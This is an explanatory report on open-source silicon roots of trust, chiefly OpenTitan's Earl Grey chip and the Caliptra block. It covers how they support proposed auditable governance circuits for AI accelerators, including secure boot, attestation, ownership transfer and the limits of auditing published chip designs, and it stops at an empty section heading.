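# Open-source silicon roots of trust and auditable governance circuits for AI chips

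## What a silicon root of trust does and what publishing its design can show

A silicon root of trust is a small piece of hardware that decides which code a device may run and produces signed evidence of what the device is running. It can be a separate chip or a block inside a larger one, and every later security check in the device depends on it. Makers of security chips have traditionally kept their designs secret, but two projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, publish theirs. OpenTitan is a security chip now in mass production, and Caliptra is a block that many companies build into their data-centre chips. Anyone may read, simulate and reuse the logic of either.

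Some researchers want to build on the same idea to govern artificial intelligence. They propose a governance block, a circuit in or beside an AI chip that reports on or limits the chip's use under an agreed rule. Governments that distrust each other would have to rely on this circuit, so Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that its design would have to be fully open source and auditable. How far publishing a design can justify trust in a chip depends on what a root of trust does and how much of the finished chip the design describes.

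### Secure boot and attestation

A server card with a root of trust might leave the factory with a short boot program in read-only memory (ROM), a public key in one-time-programmable memory (whose bits nobody can reset), and a random secret number unique to that card. The rest of the firmware sits in rewritable memory, where an attacker could replace it.

OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* documentation describes how Earl Grey, the project's stand-alone chip, starts up through a chain of checks called secure boot. When the power comes on, the ROM code runs first. It reads a header attached to the next piece of firmware, which gives the firmware's location, its signatures and the public key that supposedly matches them. It then computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the firmware changes, and uses the key to check the signatures against the hash.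 The hardware allows only the ROM code to execute until the check succeeds. If the check fails, the ROM code tries a second stored copy, and if that fails too, the device does not boot. Firmware that passes takes control and checks the next stage in the same way, using the keys of the device's current owner. Because nobody can change the ROM later, Earl Grey by default requires two signatures on the first piece of firmware, one conventional and one meant to withstand quantum computers.

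The key in one-time-programmable memory is needed because the public key in the firmware's header does not prove that the firmware is authorised. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* page points out that an attacker can sign a malicious image with any key and enclose the matching public key. The ROM code therefore uses the enclosed key only to select one of the authorised keys that the factory stored, and it stops the boot if none matches.

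Secure boot keeps unsigned code out, but it tells nobody outside the device what happened. Unless the device also enforces a minimum version, it will accept any release the maker ever signed, including one with a hole that someone found later. Attestation deals with this: the chip issues a signed statement of its identity and its code, which a remote party can check. The signing key comes out of the boot process itself. Before handing over, the boot code "measures" the next stage, which means that it records the stage's hash, and mixes the measurement with the device secret. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), an industry standard, gives this as one permitted formula:

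CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

UDS is the unique device secret, FMC is the first measured code, and H is a hash function. HMAC is a function that mixes a key with a message so that nobody can work back to the key. The result, CDI, is the compound device identifier.

Suppose version 1 of the firmware hashes to *a* and version 2 to *b*. A card with the secret *s* computes HMAC(*s*, *a*) when it runs version 1 and HMAC(*s*, *b*) when it runs version 2, and the two values have no visible relation. A card with a different secret computes different values from the same firmware. Malware that replaces version 1 has a different hash, so it receives a different value and doesn't get version 1's keys. It can't compute those keys either, because the boot code shuts off access to *s* before handing over control.

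The device generates a pair of signing keys from the derived value. A verifier has no reason to trust a signature from an unknown key, so each stage also signs a certificate for the next stage's key and includes the measurement in that certificate. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, this chain of certificates starts at the chip vendor's certificate authority, which endorses each device's hardware identity during manufacture. A remote verifier checks the card by sending it a fresh random number, which the card signs together with its measurements. The verifier then follows the certificates up to the vendor and compares the measurements with the hashes of firmware it approves.

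The Trusted Computing Group notes that the engine that computes the identifier does not measure itself, so the result does not reveal changes to the engine, and users have to trust it. They also have to trust the factory. According to CHIPS Alliance, the first version of Caliptra allowed an attacker in the supply chain to submit their own certificate request and pass off another device as the real one. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of these requests. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) point out in *MJOLNIR* that flaws in the boot ROM or the circuitry become permanent once the chip is fabricated, so they remain in every chip already deployed.

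### What a governance block would add

An ordinary root of trust can report which firmware an AI chip has loaded, but not what the chip then computes. A governance block would monitor the computation itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes FlexHEG, a proposed design for governance processors that rival states could audit. The paper lists what such a block might observe: the contents of the AI chip's memory, the instructions sent to it, network traffic, performance counters and power use. The block could use this data to sign a usage report stating, for instance, that training a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations, without revealing the exact number.

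It could also enforce an expiring licence, so that the AI chip runs large jobs only while the block holds a current permit from whichever authority the rule names. For a location check, a server at a known place would send a challenge and the block would sign a reply. A round trip of 10 milliseconds would prove that the signing key is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal can travel faster than light.

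All of this depends on the root of trust. If the owner of the AI chip could load altered firmware into the governance block, the owner could make it sign any number. If the owner could copy the block's key, a computer in another country could answer the location challenge. An expiring licence needs both a signature check and a clock that the owner cannot turn back. Petrie and Aarne also ask for an update process that works if and only if the required parties have approved the update, which amounts to secure boot with several key holders instead of one.

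The governance block would also inherit the root of trust's weaknesses. In a common attack on secure boot, the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the supply voltage at the moment of the signature check, so that the check wrongly succeeds. This is a form of fault injection, which means physically disturbing a chip to cause an error that helps the attacker. The owner of an AI chip has physical access to it and can try as many times as they like.

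### From source code to silicon

A chip design starts as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what each storage element in the circuit will hold after each tick of the clock. For example, a line of RTL might set a "boot allowed" bit to 1 only if two hash values match. A synthesis program translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Another program places the gates on the chip's surface and routes the wires to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer. The designers send the layout as a GDSII file to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips from layouts that others supply.

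Designers build the layout largely from standard cells, ready-drawn gates from the foundry's library, instead of drawing each gate by hand. The layout follows the process design kit, the foundry's files on what its process can make. Each layer is then made into one or more masks, plates that carry the pattern to be projected onto the silicon. After fabrication, the chips are cut apart, packaged and tested, and someone burns in the keys.

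People can interfere at any of these steps. Bunnie Huang, a hardware designer who used to work in the chip business, recalls in *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* that he has edited masks and found chips "surprisingly malleable" even after the design had gone to manufacturing. After the chip leaves the factory, couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers can also tamper with it.

"Open source" seldom covers the whole path. The usual position looks like this:

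| Layer | Contents | Usual status |
|---|---|---|
| RTL | The logic of the circuit | Published |
| Firmware | Boot ROM code and later stages | Published |
| Tests and documents | Simulations, specifications, threat models | Published |
| Netlist and layout | Gates and their geometry | Withheld, because they embody the foundry's cells |
| Process design kit and standard cells | The foundry's rules and ready-drawn gates | Confidential |
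| Memory and analogue blocks | Storage, clock generators, voltage regulators | Confidential, under licence |
| Production keys and device secrets | Signing keys, per-chip random numbers | Secret by necessity |

Huang's own chip, the Baochip-1x, shows which parts of a "mostly open" design tend to stay closed. A commercial foundry makes the chip in a 22-nanometre process. Huang (2026), in *Baochip-1x*, explains that he has published the RTL for everything that computes on data, while the internal bus framework, USB interface circuit, clock generator, voltage regulators, and input and output pads remain closed. He defends the compromise by comparing the closed parts to wires, because what goes in at one end should come out at the other, and a tester can check that from outside. He concedes that this cannot rule out a backdoor. The comparison suits a bus better than a clock generator or a voltage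 regulator, since a disturbance in either of those can make correct logic give a wrong answer. A hidden trigger there could have the same effect as an attacker's voltage glitch.

Even a fully published design leaves some values for the manufacturer to fill in. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* page, each chip's identity depends on a root key in one-time-programmable memory and on a "hardware revision secret", which the chip's maker encodes in the gates before sending the design to the foundry. An outsider therefore cannot predict all of a genuine chip's circuitry exactly from the published source, and an inspector has to know where to expect differences before calling one tampering.

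### Three questions for an auditor

Anyone relying on a chip someone else made needs to know whether the design is sound, whether the chip matches that design, and whether it is connected so that it governs what it should. Publishing the design alone lets them check only the first, and only for the layers that are public.

Publishing the design lets outsiders check whether it is sound. They can read the RTL and firmware, run the tests, simulate attacks and try to prove that the signature check cannot be bypassed. They may still miss flaws, but they don't need anyone's permission to look, and a government can assign the work to its own engineers.

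Checking that a given chip matches the published design is much harder. With software, an expert can review the source, build the program and publish a hash, and users can check their copies against the hash just before running them. Huang argues that chips have no equivalent "hardware hash function". When he wrote, an inspector could dissolve a chip layer by layer under an electron microscope, destroying it, or use an X-ray imaging instrument the size of a building. He has since designed the Baochip-1x to suit IRIS, his method of inspecting silicon without destroying it. The talk abstract *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware* states that there is "no essential link" between the published source and the object on the user's desk.

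Attestation does not show that a chip matches its published design. A chip with a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to its circuit, can still hold a genuine key and return a correct report. It can also falsify the hashes, because the hardware computes them.

A published design gives inspectors a reference to compare with images of a chip, which show very little on their own. Huang's conclusion that open hardware is exactly as trustworthy as closed hardware is therefore too strong as a general verdict, and he grants in the same passage that an open design can embody a more correct and transparent intent. Petrie and Aarne pair publication with physical scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest using programmable chips, whose uniform structure leaves fewer places to hide a change, and sets of processors from different manufacturers that check each other's results.

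Even a flawless governance block will sign false reports if it reads false data. Petrie and Aarne warn that a plug-in device reading an AI chip's memory over the server's expansion bus depends on several components in between, and a capable attacker might use any of them to feed it false values. A block on the same piece of silicon as the AI processor is much harder to feed false data, but adding one requires the AI chip maker's cooperation and probably years of preparation.

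Although Caliptra sits inside the chip it serves, CHIPS Alliance lists manipulated measurements from the surrounding chip as a possible attack. An auditor would need that chip's design to judge the risk, at least for the data path and the off switch, but AI chip makers generally treat the design as proprietary.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and physical devices

The case for publishing security designs goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 treatise on military ciphers. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) writes that in its modern form, the principle requires a cryptosystem's security to depend only on the choice of its keys, and everything else should be considered public knowledge. Claude Shannon restated Kerckhoffs's principle as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas adds more generally that every secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and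 its users should be able to replace them easily.

Published roots of trust follow Kerckhoffs's principle in their cryptography, but the principle is harder to apply to the physical chip. Kerckhoffs was thinking of the telegraph, where an enemy could intercept messages and even steal the apparatus without getting the key, which was kept elsewhere. Someone attacking a security chip may own the chip, with the key inside it. The attacker can inject faults or measure side channels, which leak information through power use, timing or radiation. A published design helps the attacker decide where to probe and when to inject a fault.

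A leaked secret is also much harder to replace in silicon than in a code book. OpenTitan has spare slots for the maker's public keys, but invalidating a leaked signing key protects only chips made afterwards. Caliptra's hardware identity cannot be renewed, and an owner who wants to add fresh randomness has only two small slots of fuses to burn.

European certification rules give a chip credit for keeping its design secret. Under *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, evaluators award points for every difficulty an attacker must overcome, first to devise an attack and then to repeat it on another device. More points mean a more resistant chip. Needing only public knowledge of the design scores 0. For devising the attack, needing information that the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement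 scores 2, information open only to discrete teams inside the company 4, "critical" information 6, and information known to a handful of individuals 9. For comparison, needing equipment that costs more than €200,000 normally scores 5.

A chip maker who publishes everything loses those points. Huang thinks that open chips probably score worse for this reason. Large customers will not buy security chips without a certificate, so he sees the scoring as a cause of the industry's secrecy. Petrie and Aarne offer another explanation: attackers have a greater advantage in hardware security than in cryptography, so defenders accept whatever delay obscurity provides.

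Under the same rules, the advantage can be short-lived. ENISA assumes that one attacker devises an attack and writes it down as a script, and a different attacker then carries it out. The agency considers it "unusual" for the second attacker to need sensitive or critical design information. Design secrecy makes the first attack harder but usually does little to prevent later ones, and once the information is out, the maker cannot change the circuit in chips already sold.

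## OpenTitan: a published security chip in mass production

OpenTitan grew out of Google's frustration with security chips it could not inspect. In Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), Cyrus Stoller and Miguel Osorio write that the company began shipping devices with roots of trust from outside vendors in 2009. The vendors gave little or no access to their source code, and by 2014 Google had decided it needed its own design. It developed a chip called Titan, which checks that machines in its data centres boot from a known good state. Titan inspired OpenTitan, according to VentureBeat's *Google announces OpenTitan, an open source silicon root of trust project*.

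Work on the public design started in 2018, and Google's *OpenTitan* (2019) announced it on 5 November 2019. The founding partners included ETH Zurich, the security company G+D, the Taiwanese chip maker Nuvoton, the storage company Western Digital, and lowRISC, a not-for-profit company in Cambridge that manages the project. According to OpenTitan's timeline, the partners froze the RTL of Earl Grey, the stand-alone chip, in June 2023 and sent the design for manufacture that November. They had validated chips in February 2024, and Nuvoton began production a year later. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced on 4 March 2026 that Chromebooks containing Nuvoton's chip were on sale.

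More than six years passed between OpenTitan's public launch and the first product, even though Google already had experience with Titan. A governance block designed from scratch would probably take a similar amount of time, though reusing OpenTitan's parts could shorten that.

It is less clear whether the chip also runs in Google's data centres. In February 2025 Google planned to release the first Chromebooks with the chip that year and expected to install it in data centres shortly afterwards. In March 2026 the company described the data centre work as "underway" and expected to finish it later that year. lowRISC's home page lists OpenTitan as "in production for Google Chromebooks and datacentres", which could mean only that Nuvoton is making chips for both. A Google Cloud document, *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, lists OpenTitan among the open projects that the company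 uses, beside its Titan chips, but doesn't state whether Nuvoton's chip is in any server. As of early December 2026, Google had not announced that it had installed the chip in its data centres, and the Chromebook was the only confirmed use of Earl Grey in a product.

### Who controls the design

Formally, lowRISC has final authority over OpenTitan. Under the project's *Technical Charter*, a steering committee oversees the work. Each voting member has one vote, and most decisions must be unanimous. If the members cannot agree, any of them can refer the matter to lowRISC's board of directors. The board also appoints a Project Director, who can approve or reject technical proposals alone, and lowRISC owns the trademarks. Google therefore has no formal veto over the project as a whole, but like any voting member, it can block a decision that requires unanimity and refer it to the board.

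The companies that pay for the project also help direct it. lowRISC's *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable* (2026) describes gold, silver and bronze memberships. Gold members sit on the Governing Board and help decide what the project builds next. Most contributions come from members and academics, because lowRISC wants to know who wrote each piece of code and whether they had the right to give it away.

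The project publishes the design under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to copy, change, manufacture and sell it without paying, becoming a member or publishing their changes. A government could review one version of the source, keep a copy and go on using it whatever lowRISC's board later decided, but it would need permission to call the resulting chip OpenTitan.

Some of the evidence about the design's quality is not public. OpenTitan's membership page lists these items among the benefits for paying members:

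- full test and coverage reports, from the bronze tier upwards
- reports on gaps in test coverage, integration documents, fault-injection checks made before manufacture and help with certification, from the silver tier upwards
- the checklist for sending a chip to manufacture, use of the trademark and advance notice of security flaws, for gold members only

An auditor would particularly want the reports on coverage gaps, which show what the project's own tests have not covered. Public bodies can join free or at a reduced rate, though the benefits they receive are negotiable. Advance notice of flaws would be harder to reconcile with a treaty. Gold members can learn about a flaw before a fix exists if they sign a further non-disclosure agreement. Under the same arrangement for a governance block, companies in one country might know how to defeat it while another country's inspectors did not.

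### The parts of Earl Grey

Earl Grey is a complete small computer. Its processor core, Ibex, executes 32-bit instructions from RISC-V, an open instruction set. OpenTitan's datasheet lists a 100 MHz clock, 128 KiB of working memory, 1 MiB of flash for firmware, 32 KiB of boot ROM and 2 KiB of one-time-programmable memory for the chip.

Most of the features that distinguish Ibex from an ordinary small processor are meant to resist physical attack. The chip has two copies of the core running in lockstep. Both execute the same program while a circuit compares them, so a fault that affects only one copy produces a mismatch. Ibex also takes the same time over an operation whatever the data. It can insert dummy instructions, and its clock is slightly irregular, which makes it harder for an attacker to align thousands of power measurements for averaging or to target one exact instruction.

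Separate circuits do most of the cryptography. One handles AES encryption, two compute hashes and keyed hashes from the SHA-2 and SHA-3 families, and a programmable accelerator called OTBN does the large-number arithmetic for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. A random number generator supplies fresh keys and challenges. The alert handler receives warnings from these and other blocks and controls the chip's response to a critical security event.

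The chip must also let factory engineers test its internals without giving the same access to someone attacking a customer's chip. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* documentation explains that the maker sets a life-cycle state in one-time-programmable memory as the chip moves through manufacture. The states include TEST_UNLOCKED for testing, DEV for development, PROD for normal use and RMA for chips sent back to the maker. A life-cycle controller turns signals on and off according to the state. One signal opens a test port into the one-time-programmable memory, and another allows the hardware to read the root key stored there.

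The state itself needs protection, because an attacker who changed PROD to RMA might gain access meant for the maker. As one precaution, the constants in lowRISC's source code repeat the five-bit state number six times in the value that software reads. PROD is state 17, or 10001 in binary, and RMA is 10011. To make software read one as the other, an attacker would have to flip the same bit in all six copies.

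The last major part is the key manager, which derives the chip's keys in hardware and hides the most sensitive ones from software. The chip has two identities. The maker, which OpenTitan calls the silicon creator, assigns a permanent identity during manufacture that a buyer can use to check that the chip is genuine. The second identity is tied to both the chip and its current owner, and it changes when ownership does.

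### Eight bits between true and false

The same precaution appears in the way OpenTitan's firmware stores a simple yes or no. Ordinary C code treats 0 as false and any other number as true. If an attacker's fault flips one bit of a zero at the right moment, "signature invalid" becomes "signature valid". Security-critical code in OpenTitan uses these values instead:

| Meaning | Hexadecimal | Binary, 11 bits |
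|---|---|---|
| True | 0x739 | 111 0011 1001 |
| False | 0x1d4 | 001 1101 0100 |

The two patterns differ in eight of their eleven bits. A fault that flips up to seven bits of "false" therefore gives a number that is neither true nor false, which the code can treat as a sign of attack. According to a comment in OpenTitan's *Software APIs*, the developers chose the numbers at random within certain limits. Both had to fit in 11 bits so that the processor could load them with a single instruction, and neither could be the other with every bit inverted. The comment gives no reason for the last rule, but the rule presumably guards against a fault that inverts all the bits at once.

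Instead of changing a value, an attacker might make the processor skip the instruction that tests it. OpenTitan's code therefore repeats important tests, using a library check for conditions that must already be true if the program has run normally. For example, after the firmware has tested that a signature is valid and entered the branch for valid signatures, it can repeat the test. If a voltage glitch made the processor skip the first test, the second should catch the error, so the attacker needs two well-timed faults.

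Publishing the numbers helps an attacker very little, because someone who knows that true is encoded as 0x739 still has to flip eight particular bits. The source code also shows where each check is and how many there are, which is more useful to an attacker deciding when to fire a laser at the chip.

### Replacing the maker's control over firmware

A company that buys a closed security chip often depends on the maker to sign the chip's firmware. OpenTitan's ownership transfer lets the buyer install its own keys and sign its own updates. According to OpenTitan's draft specification, the buyer can do this without the manufacturer's "assistance (or interference)".

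Suppose a cloud company sells a server to a bank. The cloud company wipes its secrets from the chip and then sends an unlock command, signed with a key reserved for this purpose. The command includes a 64-bit random number that the chip generated earlier. The chip generates a new number after each successful command, so nobody can replay an old one. The cloud company can unlock the chip for any new owner, or it can include the bank's public key in the command to unlock the chip only for the bank.

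The bank then writes its keys and settings into a spare area of the chip's memory and loads its own firmware. If the chip finds no valid firmware from the bank, it starts the old owner's firmware and the bank can try again. Once the bank's firmware has started, the bank signs a command to complete the transfer. The chip replaces the old owner's settings and locks itself, and from then on it runs only application firmware that the bank has signed.

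The new owner also needs keys that the old owner cannot reproduce. OpenTitan's key documentation gives the derivation:

OwnerIntermediateKey = KM_DERIVE(CreatorRootKey, OwnerRootSecret | SoftwareBindingValue)

KM_DERIVE is the key manager's derivation function, and the vertical bar joins two values. CreatorRootKey comes from the factory and stays the same. OwnerRootSecret is a random value that the chip replaces at each transfer, so every key further down the chain changes with the owner.

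The bank does not control everything. The chip runs a stage called ROM_EXT between the ROM and the owner's firmware. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the silicon creator signs this stage, which checks and carries out ownership commands. The creator cannot unlock a chip that has a current owner. But anyone who obtained the creator's signing key and could write new code to the chip's flash could install a ROM_EXT that ignored these rules. Attestation should expose the change, but the owner's signature check would not, because it runs after ROM_EXT.

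A maker can also sell a version of the chip with ownership transfer disabled. That version's ROM_EXT contains the keys of one fixed owner. The published source supports both versions, so a buyer who wants independence from the maker has to check which one is on the circuit board.

### What the tests cover

Google reports that both the individual blocks and the complete Earl Grey design have functional and code coverage above 90%, and that the project runs more than 40,000 tests every night. Code coverage measures how much of the RTL the tests have exercised. Functional coverage measures how many of the situations listed by the engineers have occurred in simulation, such as a reset that arrives while the chip is writing a key.

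These figures are unusually high for an open hardware project, and Google describes them as meeting the highest industry standards. They still leave up to a tenth of the code or the listed situations untested, and functional coverage excludes any situation that nobody thought to list. A test can also run a faulty line without detecting the wrong result. AI agents have since found flaws in OpenTitan code. The nightly tests are better suited to catching new mistakes soon after someone makes them, which matters because the design received more than 26,000 changes between its launch and March 2026.

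Other checks look for specific kinds of error. *The Boot Chip That Hates Black Boxes* (2026) recounts how lowRISC and the security company Cycuity traced the flow of secret information through the controller for the one-time-programmable memory. They confirmed that a random key built into the circuit did not reach the controller's outputs, but they found some intermediate values at the output of a scrambling circuit. They judged the risk low but recommended a fix. An ordinary functional test would probably have missed this, because the controller was returning the right answers.

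### The Fraunhofer laboratory evaluation

Simulation of the RTL cannot show how a finished chip behaves under a laser. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German applied security research institute, tested engineering samples and production chips. In the institute's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, Nisha Jacob Kabakci and Marc Schink describe an attacker with advanced equipment and physical access to the chip.

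The team opened the packages with chemical etching and precision milling. They located the security-critical parts from the faint light that working transistors emit. They then tried to extract keys by measuring side channels, and to disturb the program with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. Their targets included Ibex, the memory, OTBN and the other cryptographic accelerators. lowRISC supplied test firmware.

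Fraunhofer AISEC published the attacker model, the methods and the list of targets. An open catalogue of side-channel and fault-injection tests, which the partners extended during the work, is also public. The institute did not publish:

- how many power measurements an attack on each accelerator needed, or whether any attack recovered a key
- how often the laser or electromagnetic faults succeeded
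- which weaknesses the team found, and how serious they were
- which of those weaknesses remain in the chips that Nuvoton sells

The team seems to have found something. lowRISC's *Fraunhofer AISEC joins OpenTitan coalition as an official security testing partner* (2026) mentions "several hardening measures" that resulted from the work, without naming them, and says they benefit future chip designs and deployments. Firmware changes could reach existing chips, but circuit changes would have to wait for the next version.

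Fraunhofer AISEC argues that outsiders can reproduce its results because OpenTitan is open source. Outsiders can repeat the methods, but without published measurements they have nothing to compare their results with. They would also need chips that accept test firmware, which a locked chip from a Chromebook would reject.

The institute's laboratory site, not the chip, holds a certificate at EAL7, the highest assurance level in the Common Criteria, an international security certification scheme. Fraunhofer AISEC was independent of the design team during the evaluation in that it had not written the RTL, but it worked with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton. It joined the project as a testing partner in June 2026 and is also helping to develop another chip based on OpenTitan. These ties do not make the work unreliable, but a government that distrusted the partners would still want its own laboratory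 to repeat it. The open test catalogue would save that laboratory a good deal of effort.

### What an outsider cannot see or rebuild

Google has described Nuvoton's chip as having "a fully transparent design and origin". Mark Hayter, a founder of the chip company Rivos and a partner in the project, was more exact in 2025, telling The Stack that people can examine everything "down to the register-transfer level". Nuvoton itself uses the phrase "logically open source" in OpenTitan's *The coalition*.

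Below the RTL, and in a few places beside it, an outsider lacks the following:

- **The final netlist and layout.** Anyone can generate a netlist from the published RTL, but different tools, settings and cell libraries would give a different one from Nuvoton's.
- **The foundry's process design kit and standard cells.**
- **The memory circuits.** OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* documentation refers to the "proprietary OTP IP" behind the published controller, meaning the one-time-programmable memory itself. The flash memory is also a ready-made block specific to the manufacturing process.
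- **The analogue circuits.** OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* documents the connections and functions of a block that contains the clocks, voltage regulators, noise source and tamper sensors. The transistor-level circuit depends on the process and comes from the manufacturer.
- **The secret values that the maker builds into the gates.**
- **The creator's signing keys and the secrets of each chip.**

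The noise source deserves the most suspicion. Earl Grey's published logic tests the random bits it receives, which would catch a source that was stuck or heavily biased, but not one that produced a predictable sequence with the right statistics. Anyone who knew the sequence might work out the secret that the chip generates for a new owner, even if every line of the published RTL was correct.

Anyone building Earl Grey from the public source has to find replacements for these blocks. This is fairly easy on a programmable test chip, where ordinary memory can stand in for flash, a fixed table can stand in for the one-time-programmable memory, and the analogue block can be left out. The result reproduces Earl Grey's logic and runs the same firmware, which makes it useful for study. But it has no tamper sensors and cannot permanently record a key, so an inspector could not use it to judge how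 well Nuvoton's chip resists attack.

### One manufacturer so far

Google presents openness as a way to avoid depending on one company, and mentions "having multiple reliable suppliers" as one benefit. Customers can buy OpenTitan chips from a commercial partner or, as the licence permits, manufacture their own. Nine months after the Chromebook announcement, however, Nuvoton is still the only company known to make Earl Grey, and nobody has announced an independent production run.

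The most likely second supplier is Realtek, a large Taiwanese maker of networking chips. lowRISC's *Realtek Joins OpenTitan Coalition to Develop Discrete Hardware Root of Trust Devices* (2026) announced in June that Realtek aims to develop stand-alone chips from the design, but gave no product name or date. If Realtek succeeds, having two suppliers would protect customers better against one company's failure than against a regional crisis, because both suppliers would be Taiwanese.

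Three Fraunhofer institutes have got further with a different chip, the RISC-V Secure Element, which is based on OpenTitan with added hardware for post-quantum cryptography. GlobalFoundries made it in a 22-nanometre process in Dresden. In September 2026 the institutes announced that the prototype had passed its functional tests, according to Design & Reuse's *Fraunhofer RISC-V Secure Element Accelerates Secure Chip Development After Successful Silicon Validation*. The institutes now offer the design to other companies under licence.

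This is good evidence that a separate team can have a working chip made from OpenTitan's source at a European factory. The chip isn't a second supply of Earl Grey, because the institutes have changed the design and a working prototype is still some way from volume production. Laboratory tests against physical attack were still to come when the institutes introduced the chip in Fraunhofer IIS's *Transparent, customizable, post-quantum secure, and CRA-compliant*. The licensing arrangement also shows why an auditor would need to see the modified source as well as the original, and could not rely on the description "based on OpenTitan".

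Rivos has made a chip with Darjeeling, a version of OpenTitan built into a larger processor. lowRISC describes it as in production at Rivos. This adds a manufacturer for the OpenTitan family, but a customer could not replace Nuvoton's chip on a circuit board with Darjeeling.

OpenTitan has probably spread slowly for commercial reasons as much as technical ones. A new manufacturer gets the RTL free, but must supply the missing blocks, produce a layout, pay for masks and repeat the physical security tests, because a new layout can leak information in new ways. It also needs customers. Ran Klier, Nuvoton's product marketing director for OpenTitan, told The Stack that selling to the open market would take much more work on services and support, and called the chip "a long term product".

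A second supplier would be worth more to rival governments than a lower price, because they could check a chip's results against those of a chip from a factory that answers to a different government. Fraunhofer's chip is too different from Earl Grey for a complete comparison, but comparing the blocks they share might work.

### Using Earl Grey to govern an AI accelerator

Earl Grey could already do a limited job on a server card that contains an AI accelerator. It can connect between a device and the flash chip that holds the device's firmware, so it could check the accelerator's firmware before the accelerator loads it and attest to what it checked.

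Earl Grey could not observe what the accelerator then computed. Its USB port, the fastest of its inputs whose speed is widely known, carries at most 12 megabits per second. The memory of a modern AI accelerator delivers several terabytes per second, more than a million times as much. Even if Earl Grey could receive such a stream, its processor, with 128 KiB of working memory, could not process it. Something inside the accelerator would have to count operations, or monitor memory and network traffic, and send Earl Grey a short summary.

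As with any separate governance block, the accelerator's owner could feed Earl Grey false data. The owner could cut the wires on the circuit board and connect a device that reports a smaller number. To prevent this, the counting circuit would have to sign its reports with its own key, so the accelerator would also need a small root of trust. Earl Grey could hold the rules and the licence, but it would rely on the counting circuit for accurate evidence.

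The power to stop the accelerator raises the same difficulty, because if Earl Grey controlled only a reset wire, the owner could disconnect the wire. The accelerator would need a circuit that blocked large jobs unless it regularly received a fresh, signed permit. Earl Grey could not reliably time the permit's expiry because its timer, which keeps running while the rest of the chip sleeps, stops if someone removes the power. The authority could answer a new random challenge each time instead of relying on the chip's clock, but this would require regular contact.

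Ownership would also have to work differently on a governance chip. OpenTitan designed ownership transfer to give a buyer full control over firmware, but a governance block is meant to constrain the buyer of an AI accelerator. The parties to an agreement could instead act jointly as the owner. OpenTitan's draft specification suggests that an owner might keep its main key offline and require several people to approve its use, and the parties could require approval from several governments in the same way. They would have to protect the separate unlock key similarly, or choose the setting that prevents it from being used to transfer ownership to anyone else. They would also have to agree on who holds the silicon creator's key, because that key signs ROM_EXT, which runs before any code the parties sign.

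Putting the root of trust on the same chip as the accelerator would remove the exposed wires. Rivos has come closest to this with OpenTitan. Hayter told The Stack that the company had adapted the design to sit on its own chip, so that several chips in one package could verify each other. Rivos was also developing a graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI work, when Bloomberg's *Meta Is Said to Acquire Chips Startup Rivos to Push AI Effort* (2025) reported that Meta was buying the company. Darjeeling supplies the secure boot and attestation for such a chip. The counters, the off switch and their connections to the processor would be part of the accelerator's design, which OpenTitan's licence does not require anyone to publish.

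## Caliptra: one published block inside many companies' chips

Companies build Caliptra into their own data-centre chips, so it avoids Earl Grey's exposed wires. It is also the closest existing example of competitors building the same inspectable block. AMD and Nvidia compete in AI accelerators, and Microsoft and Google in cloud computing, but all four develop Caliptra together. They publish its RTL, firmware, tests and documentation. Each company handles the layout and the rest of the chip itself.

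Microsoft, Google and AMD announced the project in October 2022 at a meeting of the Open Compute Project, an industry group whose members share data-centre hardware designs. According to the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Nvidia joined a little later, though the project counts all four companies as founders. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* explains that the first public release, version 0.5, consisted of specifications and RTL. That December, CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group within the Linux Foundation, took over the RTL, tests and firmware, while the Open Compute Project kept the specification.

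The pressure for a common design came from buyers. SemiAnalysis reported that Microsoft and Google had wanted different forms of root of trust, so a company supplying both would have had to build two designs. After talking to engineers at the meeting, it expected both companies to require a Caliptra-based root of trust in every processor, network chip and storage controller they bought. In the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, Google's Partha Ranganathan described the aim as a block "that all of us can trust" across many suppliers' chips.

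### Who decides what goes into the block

A Technical Advisory Committee runs the project. In slides from 2025, CHIPS Alliance describes the committee as the four founding companies and states that major technical issues need three-quarters of the vote. Three companies can therefore outvote the fourth, and any two can block a change. OpenTitan's steering committee, by contrast, needs unanimity for most decisions.

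The charter that CHIPS Alliance (2023) adopted lets any company that joins the alliance and signs its agreements nominate employees to the committee. Each participating company should have one member who oversees the RTL, one who oversees the firmware and one who votes. A two-thirds vote can remove a member or amend the charter, although the alliance's board can veto an amendment. Anyone may follow the technical discussions and propose changes, but only committee members can accept them.

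CHIPS Alliance (2025) states in version 2.0 of the specification that companies are meant to adopt the RTL and firmware "as-is, without modification". Findings from a review of the common code therefore apply to every chip that contains the same version, but an undiscovered flaw also affects all of those chips. The Apache 2.0 licence allows changes, so the committee's main means of enforcing the rule is its control over the Caliptra name.

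### How Caliptra works inside a larger chip

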